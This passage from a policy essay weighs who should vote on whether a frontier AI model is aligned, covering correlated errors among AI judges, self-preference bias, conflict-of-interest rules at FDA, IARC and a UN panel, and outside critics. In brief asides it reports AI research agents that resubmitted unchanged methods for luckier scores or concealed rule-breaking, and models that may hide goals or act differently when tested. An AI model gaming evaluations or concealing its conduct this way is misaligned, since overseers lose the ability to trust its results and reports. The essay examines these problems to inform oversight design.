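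This shows some skill at alignment work, though perhaps not the skill a voter needs. People chose the benchmarks, and a voter has to judge whether doing well on them means that a model is aligned. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents that do research to be least trustworthy on judgements like this, where no clear standard exists. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Some of the agents also cheated. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score or concealed that it was breaking a rule.

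AI voters would also provide fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, almost the same as the best single model, compared with an expected 94% or so if they had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with an expected fewer than one if they had been independent. Standard corrections, such as weighting the models by accuracy, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

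Better models may be even more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models were worth about 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from different companies.

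Hossain and colleagues also tested a mixed panel of 11 models, five of them weaker ones with publicly available weights. The panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. On one set of questions, its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a harder set about safety, the mixed panel was right more often, 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Variety can therefore help or hurt, depending on how much it lowers the individual voters' accuracy.

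Models may also favour other models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the quality justified, and that GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model it tested on tasks that combine images and text. The most careful comparison, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), looked at how judges from four families rated the same answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. The choice of panel changed 18.5% of the results, compared with a panel that balanced the families.

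The bias is not universal. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen model was slightly harsher on its own family than the other judges were. *UDA* (2025) found that on one benchmark some models underrated their own answers by as much as 38%, while others overrated theirs by up to 90%. These studies tested how models judge the quality of written answers, and a model that prefers familiar prose might still report that its successor had tried to sabotage a test. In Awuni and colleagues' data, much of the preference was associated with how predictable the judge found the text. If predictability is the cause, barring models from judging their own family would remove only part of the problem, because models from different companies may also write alike.

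The best argument for counting AI votes is that organisers can test AI candidates far more thoroughly than human ones. An AI auditor could examine hundreds of models with planted flaws in the time a person needs for a few, so organisers could much more easily measure its accuracy and how far its errors overlap with people's. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike human ones. They see this as a danger because reviewers may not recognise such mistakes, but it could help a mixed vote if people and AI systems were wrong about different models.

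But an AI that knows it is being tested may behave differently in the real vote. Voters who worry that a new model is hiding its goals have the same reason to worry about an AI voter, especially an earlier model from the same developer. They would need to decide whether the AI voter could be trusted before relying on its vote. There is also no obvious way to count AI voters. A developer could run 10,000 copies of one model overnight, and even one vote per company would overstate the number of separate opinions if the companies' models shared most of their errors.

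For now, AI systems should be able to present evidence but not vote. If an AI auditor finds a transcript in which a model lies to its operators, people can read the transcript and decide for themselves, even if they don't trust the auditor. But if the auditor reports that it found nothing, they have much less to check.

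## Can people with ties to developers vote?

People whose judgement is open to doubt because of who pays them might give evidence without voting, as an AI system could. The effect of rules that exclude such people, like Tegmark's and the EU panel's, depends on which ties they cover. An engineer with a salary and shares, a professor with a small grant and a nonprofit tester with free computing credits all have ties to a developer, but these put different pressures on their votes.

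### The kinds of tie

| Tie | Pressure on the voter | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | The employer can promote or dismiss her | "Safe" for its own model |
| Shares | Their value depends on the verdict | "Safe" for that developer |
| Research grant | The developer may not renew it | "Safe", probably more weakly |
| Model access or computing credits | The developer may withdraw them | "Safe", probably more weakly |
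| Hopes of a job | A future employer may look at how she voted | "Safe" for any developer she might join |
| Grant from a philanthropy whose donor invested in a developer | She may want to please the donor | Unclear |
| Job or reputation built on the danger | Both may suffer if people stop worrying | "Not safe" |

Salary and shares often go together, but they create different incentives. Suppose an engineer owns shares worth $2 million, and a "not safe" verdict would cut their value by 10%. That verdict would cost her $200,000 however she voted. If there is a one-in-20 chance that her vote decides the result, voting "not safe" would cost her $10,000 on average. Losing her job because of her vote would probably cost her much more. A secret ballot would therefore protect her from her employer, but it would not remove the incentive created by her shares. If she left the company, she would no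 longer depend on the salary but might keep the shares for years.

The hope of a job at a developer is the hardest tie to detect because there is nothing to declare. A doctoral student may have no connection with any developer today but plan to apply to three of them next year.

Philanthropic funding can also tie researchers to developers. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the main private funders of alignment research, were also among Anthropic's first investors. A researcher who depends on such a donor might hesitate to call Anthropic's model unsafe. But the donor may fund alignment research because he fears AI, and might welcome a warning even if it cost him money.

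Employees of rival developers have an interest in delaying a competitor's model. But if the vote is on whether any system built by current methods can be aligned, a "no" would hurt every developer, so including rivals' employees would not balance the electorate. Some developers also benefit from a rival's success. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic and owns part of it.

Interests on the other side may have little to do with money. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats "intellectual bias", which comes from a member's convictions, separately from financial conflicts. A researcher who has warned about AI for ten years would be embarrassed to declare a model safe, as LeCun would be to declare one an existential threat. An organisation that raises money to study the danger, or sells audits to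 detect it, also has a financial interest. But a rule that excluded everyone with a known opinion would mostly leave people who had not thought much about the question.

### How far the money reaches

According to Stanford University's AI Index, industry produced almost 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. This is a share of models, not researchers, but it suggests that excluding industry would exclude most of the people who have recently built a leading system.

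There seems to be no complete public account of who funds alignment research. One large programme, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners by February 2026 and was funding 60 projects, according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026). A researcher with one of these grants might reasonably call it public money, while a critic might call it partly industry money.

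Following such links very far would remove many specialists. In the invented electorate of 100 people, excluding developer staff left 60 voters, of whom 25 (42%) would vote "safe". Suppose the organisers also excluded 10 of the 30 academics for industry grants and 12 of the 20 independent alignment researchers for money from philanthropies with investments in developers. If ties were unrelated to opinions, 16 of the remaining 38 would vote "safe", still 42%. But only eight alignment researchers would be left, fewer than the ten critics from outside the field.

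A rule that ignores indirect ties can miss industry funding. The FDA's committees on new drugs include patient and consumer representatives as well as scientists. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded that year. At 11% of meetings, the money came from the maker of the drug under review.

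The people at the meetings often did not know about these ties. Kanter and Mankowitz point out that members report them to the FDA in a section called "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the disclosure form. The instructions do not explicitly mention relationships with organisations. A form for AI voters should therefore ask who funds the voter's organisation, even if no developer has ever paid her.

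### How drug advisers voted

The best evidence on whether ties affect votes comes from the same FDA committees. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, compared the reported financial interests of 1,379 members with their votes from 1997 to 2011. Her data covered 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings. She used a logit model to estimate how the odds of a vote for the company differ between members with and without a tie, holding other measured factors fixed.

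Members with ties only to the drug's sponsor (the company seeking approval) had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the sponsor's favour, compared with members without ties. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting that way, a similar member with ties only to the sponsor would have a 60% chance. Members who served on advisory boards only for the sponsor had 4.97 times the odds, which would raise a 50% chance to 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

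The kind of tie also mattered. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) lists the exclusive ties associated with more favourable votes: owning part of the sponsor, serving on its advisory board or steering committee, and giving paid talks for it. Consulting, the most common tie, is not on that list. Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members without ties. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and warned that simply counting ties would lose some good advisers along with the bad.

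Her results are imprecise. The published p-values imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.0 to 2.1 for exclusive ties, 0.8 to 1.8 for ties to several companies, and 1.6 to 15 for the sponsor's advisory boards. The first two ranges overlap so much that the data don't show a difference between those two groups. Ties to several developers may well be less harmful than a tie to one, but it would be a mistake to treat them as harmless.

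The study also can't show that money changed anyone's mind. A company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already admire its drug. The same doubt applies to developers' staff.

The effect of such ties on a verdict could depend on how many voters have them. Suppose 8 of 60 voters have one, close to the 13% of members with a reported conflict at the median FDA meeting. If everyone would otherwise be equally likely to vote either way, the 1.49 figure adds about 0.8 votes for "safe", and the 4.97 figure adds about 2.7. If 24 of the 60 have the tie, the figures add about 2.4 and 8 votes. A few weak ties would change only a very close result, but many company advisers could seriously bias the vote.

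Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a less clear pattern on the same kind of committee. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but significantly less likely under a broader one. The association between financial ties and votes therefore depends partly on which ties a researcher counts. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted votes better than conflicts did. Two smaller studies before Pham-Kanter's had found no significant association between conflicts and votes.

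All of these studies concern outside advisers. They don't show how a company's own employees, whose salaries are a much stronger tie than an occasional fee, would vote on its product.

### When the company also produces the evidence

Voters without ties to developers may still depend on evidence from people who have them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

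The sponsored studies scored about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). Lundh and colleagues conclude that something these checks don't detect is biasing the results. For instance, a company may compare its drug with a weak alternative. A developer could similarly run a well-designed test for a danger it already knows its model doesn't pose.

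They also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. For example, if conclusions matched results in 80% of independent studies, they would match in about 66% of sponsored ones. Less evidence supported this finding (six papers), but it gives voters a reason to read a developer's results before its summary.

It is less clear whether conflicts also affect people who review others' studies, which is closer to what a voter does. *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, 2019) leaves it uncertain whether reviewers' conflicts are associated with the results of their reviews. It still advises readers to prefer reviews by people without conflicts and to read the others sceptically.

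So a rule about who may vote solves only part of the problem. Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel for relying heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do, even though the panel warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. This criticism would apply even if none of the panel's 40 members had ever received money from a developer.

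### What is known about AI experts

Nobody seems to have done a study like Pham-Kanter's for AI, and no official body has yet held the votes such a study would need. The nearest evidence comes from the AI Impacts and Field surveys, in which people in industry and academia gave broadly similar answers about catastrophic risk. Neither survey asked people to judge their own employer's model, and neither can separate the effect of a salary from the views that led someone to take the job.

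An experiment could test whether working for a developer affects how people judge its models. Researchers could plant flaws in some models and give developers' staff transcripts of the models' behaviour, telling a random half that a transcript comes from their own company and the other half that it comes from a rival. If staff missed more flaws when they thought the model was their own company's, the tie would be affecting their judgement. The stakes would be much lower than in a real vote, so a small effect would not prove that the tie was harmless.

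The EU panel could eventually provide some data. Its members' declarations of interests are public, and if the Commission also recorded how each member voted on qualified alerts, researchers could compare the two. But since current employees cannot join the panel, the data would only cover weaker ties, such as grants and former jobs.

### The dispute over the UN panel

When Guterres proposed the UN panel's members, he said they would be "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to the UN's transcript. Four of them work for large American technology companies, so he can only have meant that they do not represent their employers.

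Besides the lack of published declarations of interests, Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel had not published how much its funders gave or any conditions they set. The panel had named those funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as having its roots in technology-sector wealth. They said outsiders could not check whether anyone had captured the panel, but stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had. They also disclosed their own ties. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and their laboratory receives money from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation.

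On 25 September, four days after the panel's brief on loss of control came out, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The UN says its disclosure rule helps keep the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI impartial. The panel adds that the UN officials who support it do not direct its scientific work and that its findings need no UN approval. Kahl, who criticizes how governments handle such matters, cites the panel as a good example. He writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal (standing aside from a particular matter).

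Conflicts are therefore not a scandal by themselves. A panel of 40 leading AI experts that declared no conflicts would be more suspicious than one that declared some, because its members would probably be leaving something out. The weakness in the UN's approach is that outsiders can't see the declarations, so they have to trust the UN's handling of the conflicts.

It is also hard to say which way the reported ties would push the panel. Donors with money in OpenAI might have wanted a gentler account of the Hugging Face breach than the one the panel published. Donors with money in Anthropic, or donors who mainly fear AI, might have been happy with a harsh one. Before discounting any of the account, readers would need to know which members had which ties and who drafted which parts.

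A separate commission convened by the UN and its telecommunications agency takes the opposite approach. Its members include Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission—Full of Big Tech Execs*. Anyone can see which companies' interests these members might favor, which makes the commission's conclusions easier to interpret. But that hardly makes the commission more suitable for deciding whether those companies' models are aligned.

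### One scientist in several roles

Yoshua Bengio's position raises a different problem, because his relevant roles are mostly public and none is at a developer of frontier models. Besides his work on the EU and UN panels and the International AI Safety Report, he sits on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, which also funds a project he leads at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. Kahl examined these overlaps in November 2026.

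The grant is worth up to £697,756 over 21 months and goes to the organisation for staff and overheads, not to Bengio personally. In answer to a question in the House of Lords, the British government said that the advisory board has no role in choosing individual grants. It did not answer the part of the question about what interests board members had declared and whether any had stood aside. Kahl also notes that a board could influence who gets money by helping to set a programme's priorities, though he does not claim that this board did.

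He raises a similar point about a £720,000 contract that the government planned to award without competition to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The government reasoned that the Safety Report needed researchers and writers who answered to its chair, and that Mila could employ them. The government assessed possible conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but would not commit to publishing the assessment or a summary.

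Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions, not as allegations against Bengio. His main argument is that each institution checks only its own decision, so possibly nobody checks how the roles affect each other. In an alignment electorate, whether Bengio should vote would depend on what was being decided. He should clearly stand aside from a vote on a method developed at LawZero, but his interest in a vote on an OpenAI model would be much less direct. LawZero might attract more funding if existing methods looked dangerous, but so might almost every other alignment group, and excluding people for that reason would leave hardly anyone who had studied the problem.

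### How the cancer agency hears conflicted experts

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has long used some experts without giving them a vote. It brings scientists together for about eight days to decide how strong the evidence is that something, such as a pesticide or a type of work, can cause cancer. Under its rules (IARC, 2019), the decision is made by a Working Group, whose members the agency chooses for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

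People with critical knowledge and a conflict of interest can attend as "invited specialists". They join the discussions but cannot chair the meeting or take part in the evaluation. They may help write the section on how people come into contact with the substance, but not the sections that describe or interpret the cancer data. For example, a chemical company's engineer could explain how workers handle a solvent, but could not help decide whether it causes cancer.

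Under IARC's guidance, observers have a weaker role and may speak only when the chair invites them. IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018) disclosed that one observer at a 2018 meeting on the agency's own rules worked for a consulting firm that had done research for the American Beverage Association. The association had also paid the firm to prepare comments and had supported the observer's travel.

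Some of the agency's precautions also apply to voters. Everyone must declare both financial and non-financial interests, such as public statements on the subject. About two months before the meeting, the agency publishes the participants' names with a summary of their interests, so that outsiders can report anything missing. When the group discusses a study by one of its own members, someone not involved in the study leads the discussion. That would be a sensible rule for alignment researchers, many of whom would otherwise be assessing their own tests.

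Much of this could work for a frontier model. The developer's engineers could describe in writing how they trained the model and how customers use it, then answer questions. Voters without conflicts of interest would interpret the tests and reach the verdict.

The agency generally considers only publicly available studies, so its voters can check most of what an invited specialist tells them. But much of the evidence on a frontier model is private. An engineer who attended without a vote might be the only person in the room who knew about a failed test, and she might be afraid to mention it in front of her employer. The arrangement would work only if voters could see the records themselves or question her in private.

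The American Chemistry Council, a trade association for chemical companies, complains that the agency allows experts who work outside universities and research institutes to take part only as observers, apparently because it assumes they all have conflicts of interest. The council has an obvious interest here, but it is right that an employer's name is a crude test. A university professor with shares in OpenAI would have a stronger interest in an OpenAI model than a security engineer at a bank that uses it would.

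### What each remedy costs in knowledge

| Remedy | Knowledge it loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Almost none | The voter's incentives stay the same |
| Recusal | One person's vote on some questions | Little use if the conflict covers the whole question |
| Cooling-off period | The most recent inside knowledge | Shares and friendships can outlast it |
| Balancing opposed interests | Little | Nobody knows how strong each bias is |
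| Full exclusion | Everything the excluded people know | It may remove the best judges |
| Voice without vote | Their votes, but not their evidence | They can still persuade the voters |

Disclosure takes little effort, but committees handle it very differently. Tucker and colleagues mention the European Medicines Agency, which publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where a standing committee reviews declarations in private. Publishing declarations lets outsiders find omissions. But a reader who learns that a voter has a $100,000 grant from Google still cannot know how much less to trust her vote.

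Recusal suits someone with a narrow interest, such as the inventor of one of the tests. It works less well for developers' staff. They would have to recuse themselves from the whole vote on their employer's model, which amounts to exclusion. They could in theory vote on a rival's model, but they would have an interest in that result too.

A cooling-off period makes a former employee wait before voting. If a developer releases three models a year, someone who waits two years will be six models behind. She will still know how the company makes decisions and where it tends to cut corners, which may matter more than the details of any one model. The EU panel has no waiting period, so Miles Brundage could join less than two years after leaving OpenAI. Requiring former employees to sell any shares would remove the conflict of interest most likely to remain after they leave, without any loss of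 knowledge.

Balancing the panel excludes nobody, but it corrects the result only if the opposing biases happen to be equal, and nobody has measured them. Suppose the organisers admit equal numbers of developers' staff and researchers whose funding depends on the danger. If their interests raise the "safe" vote by 20 percentage points in the first group and lower it by 5 in the second, the combined result will still be 7.5 points too high. Even if the biases cancelled out in the total, the panel might contain few people who had judged the evidence well. Balance is more useful in the discussion, where each side has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's argument.

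Cooper and Riskind found that after an act of Congress effectively removed members with conflicts of interest from FDA committees, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and members voted for approval more often. People who worry about company influence would expect fewer votes for approval. Other changes at the same time may explain some of the increase, but the finding is a reason not to assume that an electorate without insiders would be more cautious.

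According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, the FDA regularly gave waivers to advisers with conflicts of interest when it needed their knowledge badly enough or thought the conflict was too small to affect them. An alignment panel could likewise exclude shareholders by default but admit one if nobody else understood a particular training method. But alignment has so few specialists that the organisers could describe almost any of them as irreplaceable.

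Besides accuracy, credibility is a reason to exclude people with ties to developers. InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* points out that allegations of conflict can undermine the reports of even a fully competent panel. If a model passed by two votes and five voters worked for its developer, opponents would dismiss the verdict, and those five could do little to prove them wrong.

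Letting people with ties to a developer speak but not vote loses less knowledge than excluding them, but it also leaves them more room to influence the result. According to Kanter and Mankowitz, the FDA says that a member's main impact comes through the discussion. An engineer who convinces six undecided voters has far more effect than one who only casts a vote. The voters should therefore also hear from someone who knows the subject equally well and has no tie to the developer, such as an outside evaluator who has seen the same records.

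### The case for letting insiders vote

One argument for giving insiders a vote is that they know things outsiders don't. Developers' staff have seen failed training runs, unpublished tests and warnings that managers ignored. Some of what they know is hard to convey in testimony. An engineer may have learned over several years which kinds of clean test results tend to turn out wrong, and she would use that skill to judge the evidence when voting, even if she could not fully explain it to a panel.

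They can also point to employees whose pay has not stopped them from speaking out. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe and Swante Scholz endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill while working for developers. Euronews (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic, warned in an open letter that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises. These examples show that a salary doesn't determine a person's opinion, but not how most employees would vote. People who resign or sign public statements are unusual, and satisfied employees have little reason to write open letters.

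A better argument is that an insider's objection can be worth more than an outsider's. Suppose developers' staff would call 95% of aligned models safe, but would also call 70% of misaligned ones safe. Independent researchers would call 80% of aligned models and 40% of misaligned ones safe. Start from even odds, and consider what one vote tells us:

| One vote | Chance that the model is aligned | Chance that it is misaligned |
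|---|---|---|
| Staff member says "safe" | 58% | 42% |
| Independent researcher says "safe" | 67% | 33% |
| Staff member says "not safe" | 14% | 86% |
| Independent researcher says "not safe" | 25% | 75% |

The staff member approves most models and rarely objects to a good one, so her approval is weak evidence and her objection is strong evidence. The percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to anyone with a strong interest in one answer, including a campaigner who normally calls every model dangerous but says this one is safe. We lose this information if we give every vote equal weight or exclude insiders.

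One response is to count insiders' votes only when they object. In the invented electorate, 25 of the 60 people outside the developers would vote "safe". Adding the 12 developer staff who would vote "not safe" would reduce the "safe" share from 42% to 35%. But this rule could only make approval harder, and it would penalise a developer for having more staff. It would also give a company a reason to hire people who won't object, and a rival's employees a reason to object too readily.

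It would be simpler to give insiders a right to a reasoned answer. If an employee said that the model had failed a test, the voters would have to look at her evidence and explain in writing, before they voted, why it did or did not change their view. A hundred colleagues who were happy with the model could not outvote her objection. She could also object confidentially, so that her employer would not know who had done it.

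Some insiders will object that being allowed to present evidence but not vote gives them too little say. An engineer might believe that a model is safe and that frightened outsiders are about to block it, yet have no vote to stop them. If the model is safe and they block it, the public would lose any benefits it might have brought. This risk is smaller if outsiders can understand her evidence well enough to be persuaded by it. The FDA study suggests that a committee without conflicted experts may also have less expertise, so the organisers would need to replace the knowledge they exclude, for example by recruiting former staff who have sold their shares and evaluators who have worked with several developers.

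## Should critics outside the field vote, or only be heard?

A right to a reasoned answer could also suit critics who have never worked for a developer. These critics are outside the alignment field for different reasons. Some are eminent computer scientists who doubt the field's premises, one helped found it but has no degree, and most members of the public have never read a paper about it.

### What the critics think

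In 2025 Field reported that Yann LeCun put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero, while another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, put it at 99%. LeCun thinks that language models lack things human-level intelligence needs, such as an understanding of the physical world, and that engineers can build safety into a different kind of system. He left Meta to start a company that works on such systems, so a rule against ties to developers might exclude him anyway.

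*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. It also argues that safety is not a property of a model by itself. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will go to customers or to victims of fraud. If that argument is right, a panel that examines only the model cannot determine whether it is safe.

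The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are best known for their work on AI's present harms, such as biased outputs. Bender argues that language models produce plausible text without understanding or intending anything, which would make it a mistake to ask what goals they have. Gebru argues that engineers can only test a product properly if it has a defined purpose, so nobody can show that a system meant to do everything is safe. Existential danger is apparently not the main worry of most AI researchers either. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 of them about what worried them most, though a researcher can think a danger is serious without naming it first.

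Eliezer Yudkowsky has no university degree, but he did as much as anyone to start the alignment field. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and call for a worldwide halt to its development. A rule requiring a degree or peer-reviewed papers could exclude him from the vote.

AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of the 1,007 likely American voters it surveyed preferred measures for safe deployment to either a free-for-all or a permanent ban. The public and many specialists also worry about different things. In figures cited by the podcast host Wiblin, 56% of the public were highly concerned about job losses from AI, compared with 25% of experts. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks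 to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk the least.

LeCun and Yudkowsky could both answer confidently on a ballot with only two options, "safe" and "not safe". Narayanan and Kapoor might want to reply that the question is badly posed, and Bender might say that it makes no sense, but a vote on this ballot would not let them say so.

### What the farmers and the patients knew

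The best-known case of outsiders knowing something experts did not comes from the hills of north-west England. In 1986, rain brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident, and the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne describes his interviews with the farmers.

Scientists had expected the ban to last three weeks, but some farms were still under restrictions years later. The prediction relied on studies of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The hills have acid, peaty soil, where plants keep taking it up and sheep keep eating it. The farmers did not know this chemistry either. Some ecologists later said they had known it and told the government at the time, but that physical scientists dominated the official advice.

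The farmers did know about sheep. Officials advised them to keep their lambs on the less contaminated valley grass for longer, but the farmers knew there was far too little of it and that using it up would also harm the next year's lambs. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots to test whether the mineral bentonite would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when fenced in, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

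The farmers were only partly right about where the caesium came from. Many suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, and some denied that Chernobyl was a major source. Scientists replied that the ratio of two forms of caesium pointed to Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from there. The rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

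AIDS activists in the United States went further and taught themselves virology, immunology and the statistics of drug trials, as the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996). They also knew, as many researchers did not, that desperate patients in the trials shared pills in case some had only a placebo, or secretly took other drugs. Strict rules meant to keep the data clean could therefore make it misleading. Activists argued for trials that admitted a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines they needed, and some of the government's own statisticians agreed. By the early 1990s activists had voting seats on committees of the government's AIDS trials network.

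They also made mistakes. Some had campaigned for access to dextran sulfate, a drug that turned out to be barely absorbed when patients swallowed it.

Researchers have found many similar cases, but these can't show how often outsiders are right. According to *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge*, work on the subject has relied mainly on case studies, in which local knowledge has commonly matched local conditions better than the experts' accounts. A case in which farmers were wrong would probably attract less interest. In *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book of such studies that took Wynne's as a model, the reviewer was unimpressed, finding it hardly surprising that local people struggled with the science and distrusted experts.

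The two cases support some of AI's outside critics more than others. The farmers and the patients knew how a technical plan would work where people had to carry it out. A nurse whose hospital uses AI agents might similarly know that staff approve the agents' requests without reading them, which would matter a great deal to a safety argument that relied on human approval. LeCun and Yudkowsky have theories about systems that do not exist yet, and neither case shows that an outsider's theory of that kind deserves special trust.

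### How far should participation extend?

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) accept that people without qualifications can have expertise. They argue that other sociologists showed this but failed to say where participation in technical decisions should stop. They call the question of where to stop the **problem of extension**.

Collins and Evans count people with relevant specialist experience as experts, with or without a certificate. They dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because they think the sheep farmers were simply experts, and belonged to a small group of them. By the same reasoning, scientists lose that standing when they speak outside their specialism, so on a technical question Collins and Evans group the wider scientific community with the general public. Everybody keeps their political rights as a citizen, but these are separate from the rights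 that come from expertise.

Under this rule, Yudkowsky's lack of a degree would not matter if he could show relevant skill, and Frank Wilczek's Nobel Prize in physics would not earn him a vote on whether a test for deception was valid. LeCun would be harder to place because he has contributory expertise in how models learn, which is different from experience in testing whether they deceive people.

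Outsiders with useful knowledge may not need to learn the experts' language. Collins and Evans point out that the scientists could have learned from the farmers, or that someone who understood both sides, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne, could have spoken for the farmers. An alignment panel could employ someone to help a nurse turn her worry about careless approvals into a question researchers could test.

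The rule works less well when people dispute the field itself. Collins and Evans admit they have almost nothing to say about which fields are legitimate, and they exclude astrology mainly by appealing to the shared practices of Western science. The problem Nguyen described therefore remains. Bender and LeCun reject some of the premises of alignment research, so they would choose different experts from people who accept those premises.

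Wynne and the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff both published replies to Collins and Evans in 2003. Wynne objected that they treat the question as settled and ask only who can answer it, when people in public disputes often disagree about what the question should be. The scientists in his study wanted to know how long the contamination would last, while the farmers also wanted to know whether they could trust institutions that had kept the 1957 fire so secret. Jasanoff argued that institutions help create expertise, because courts, agencies and political traditions, which differ between countries, influence whose experience counts. She also thought the public should take part to hold experts to account, whether or not it adds to their knowledge.

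Both replies are persuasive about who should help set the question, but neither gives an alignment panel a good way to decide who can interpret test results. If a panel asks whether a model obeys its operators, Gebru should be able to argue that the panel ought to ask what the model does to everyone else, but that doesn't mean she should vote on whether 1,000 test runs were independent.

The philosopher Helen Longino offers a standard that does not require deciding in advance who is right. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and later work, she argues that a community's claims count as objective only if the community has public forums for criticism, responds to that criticism, shares standards that critics can appeal to, and treats qualified members as intellectual equals. Responding to criticism means that the community's beliefs must be able to change over time because of what critics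 say.

This would require alignment researchers to answer LeCun's arguments, and LeCun to answer theirs. It would not require anyone to agree with him or give him a vote. Longino still needs some test of who is a qualified critic, but mistakes do less harm when critics are owed only an answer. Answering an unqualified critic takes a few hours of a panel's time, while letting one vote may make the verdict wrong.

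### Is "safe" a scientific conclusion?

Even perfect experts might have to make a value judgement before they could call a model safe. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in 1953, now called the argument from **inductive risk** (the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis):

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis with complete certainty.
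3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.
6. So scientists, as part of their work, make value judgements.

Rudner pointed out that we would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

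A simple formula shows how this applies to a model. Let p be the probability that the model is misaligned, A the harm from approving a misaligned model, and B the benefit lost by rejecting an aligned one. Approval has the better expected result if pA < (1 − p)B, or:

p < B ÷ (A + B)

If a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, a voter should approve only if they think the chance of misalignment is below 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Two voters who both think the chance is 5% should vote differently if one uses the first ratio and the other uses the second.

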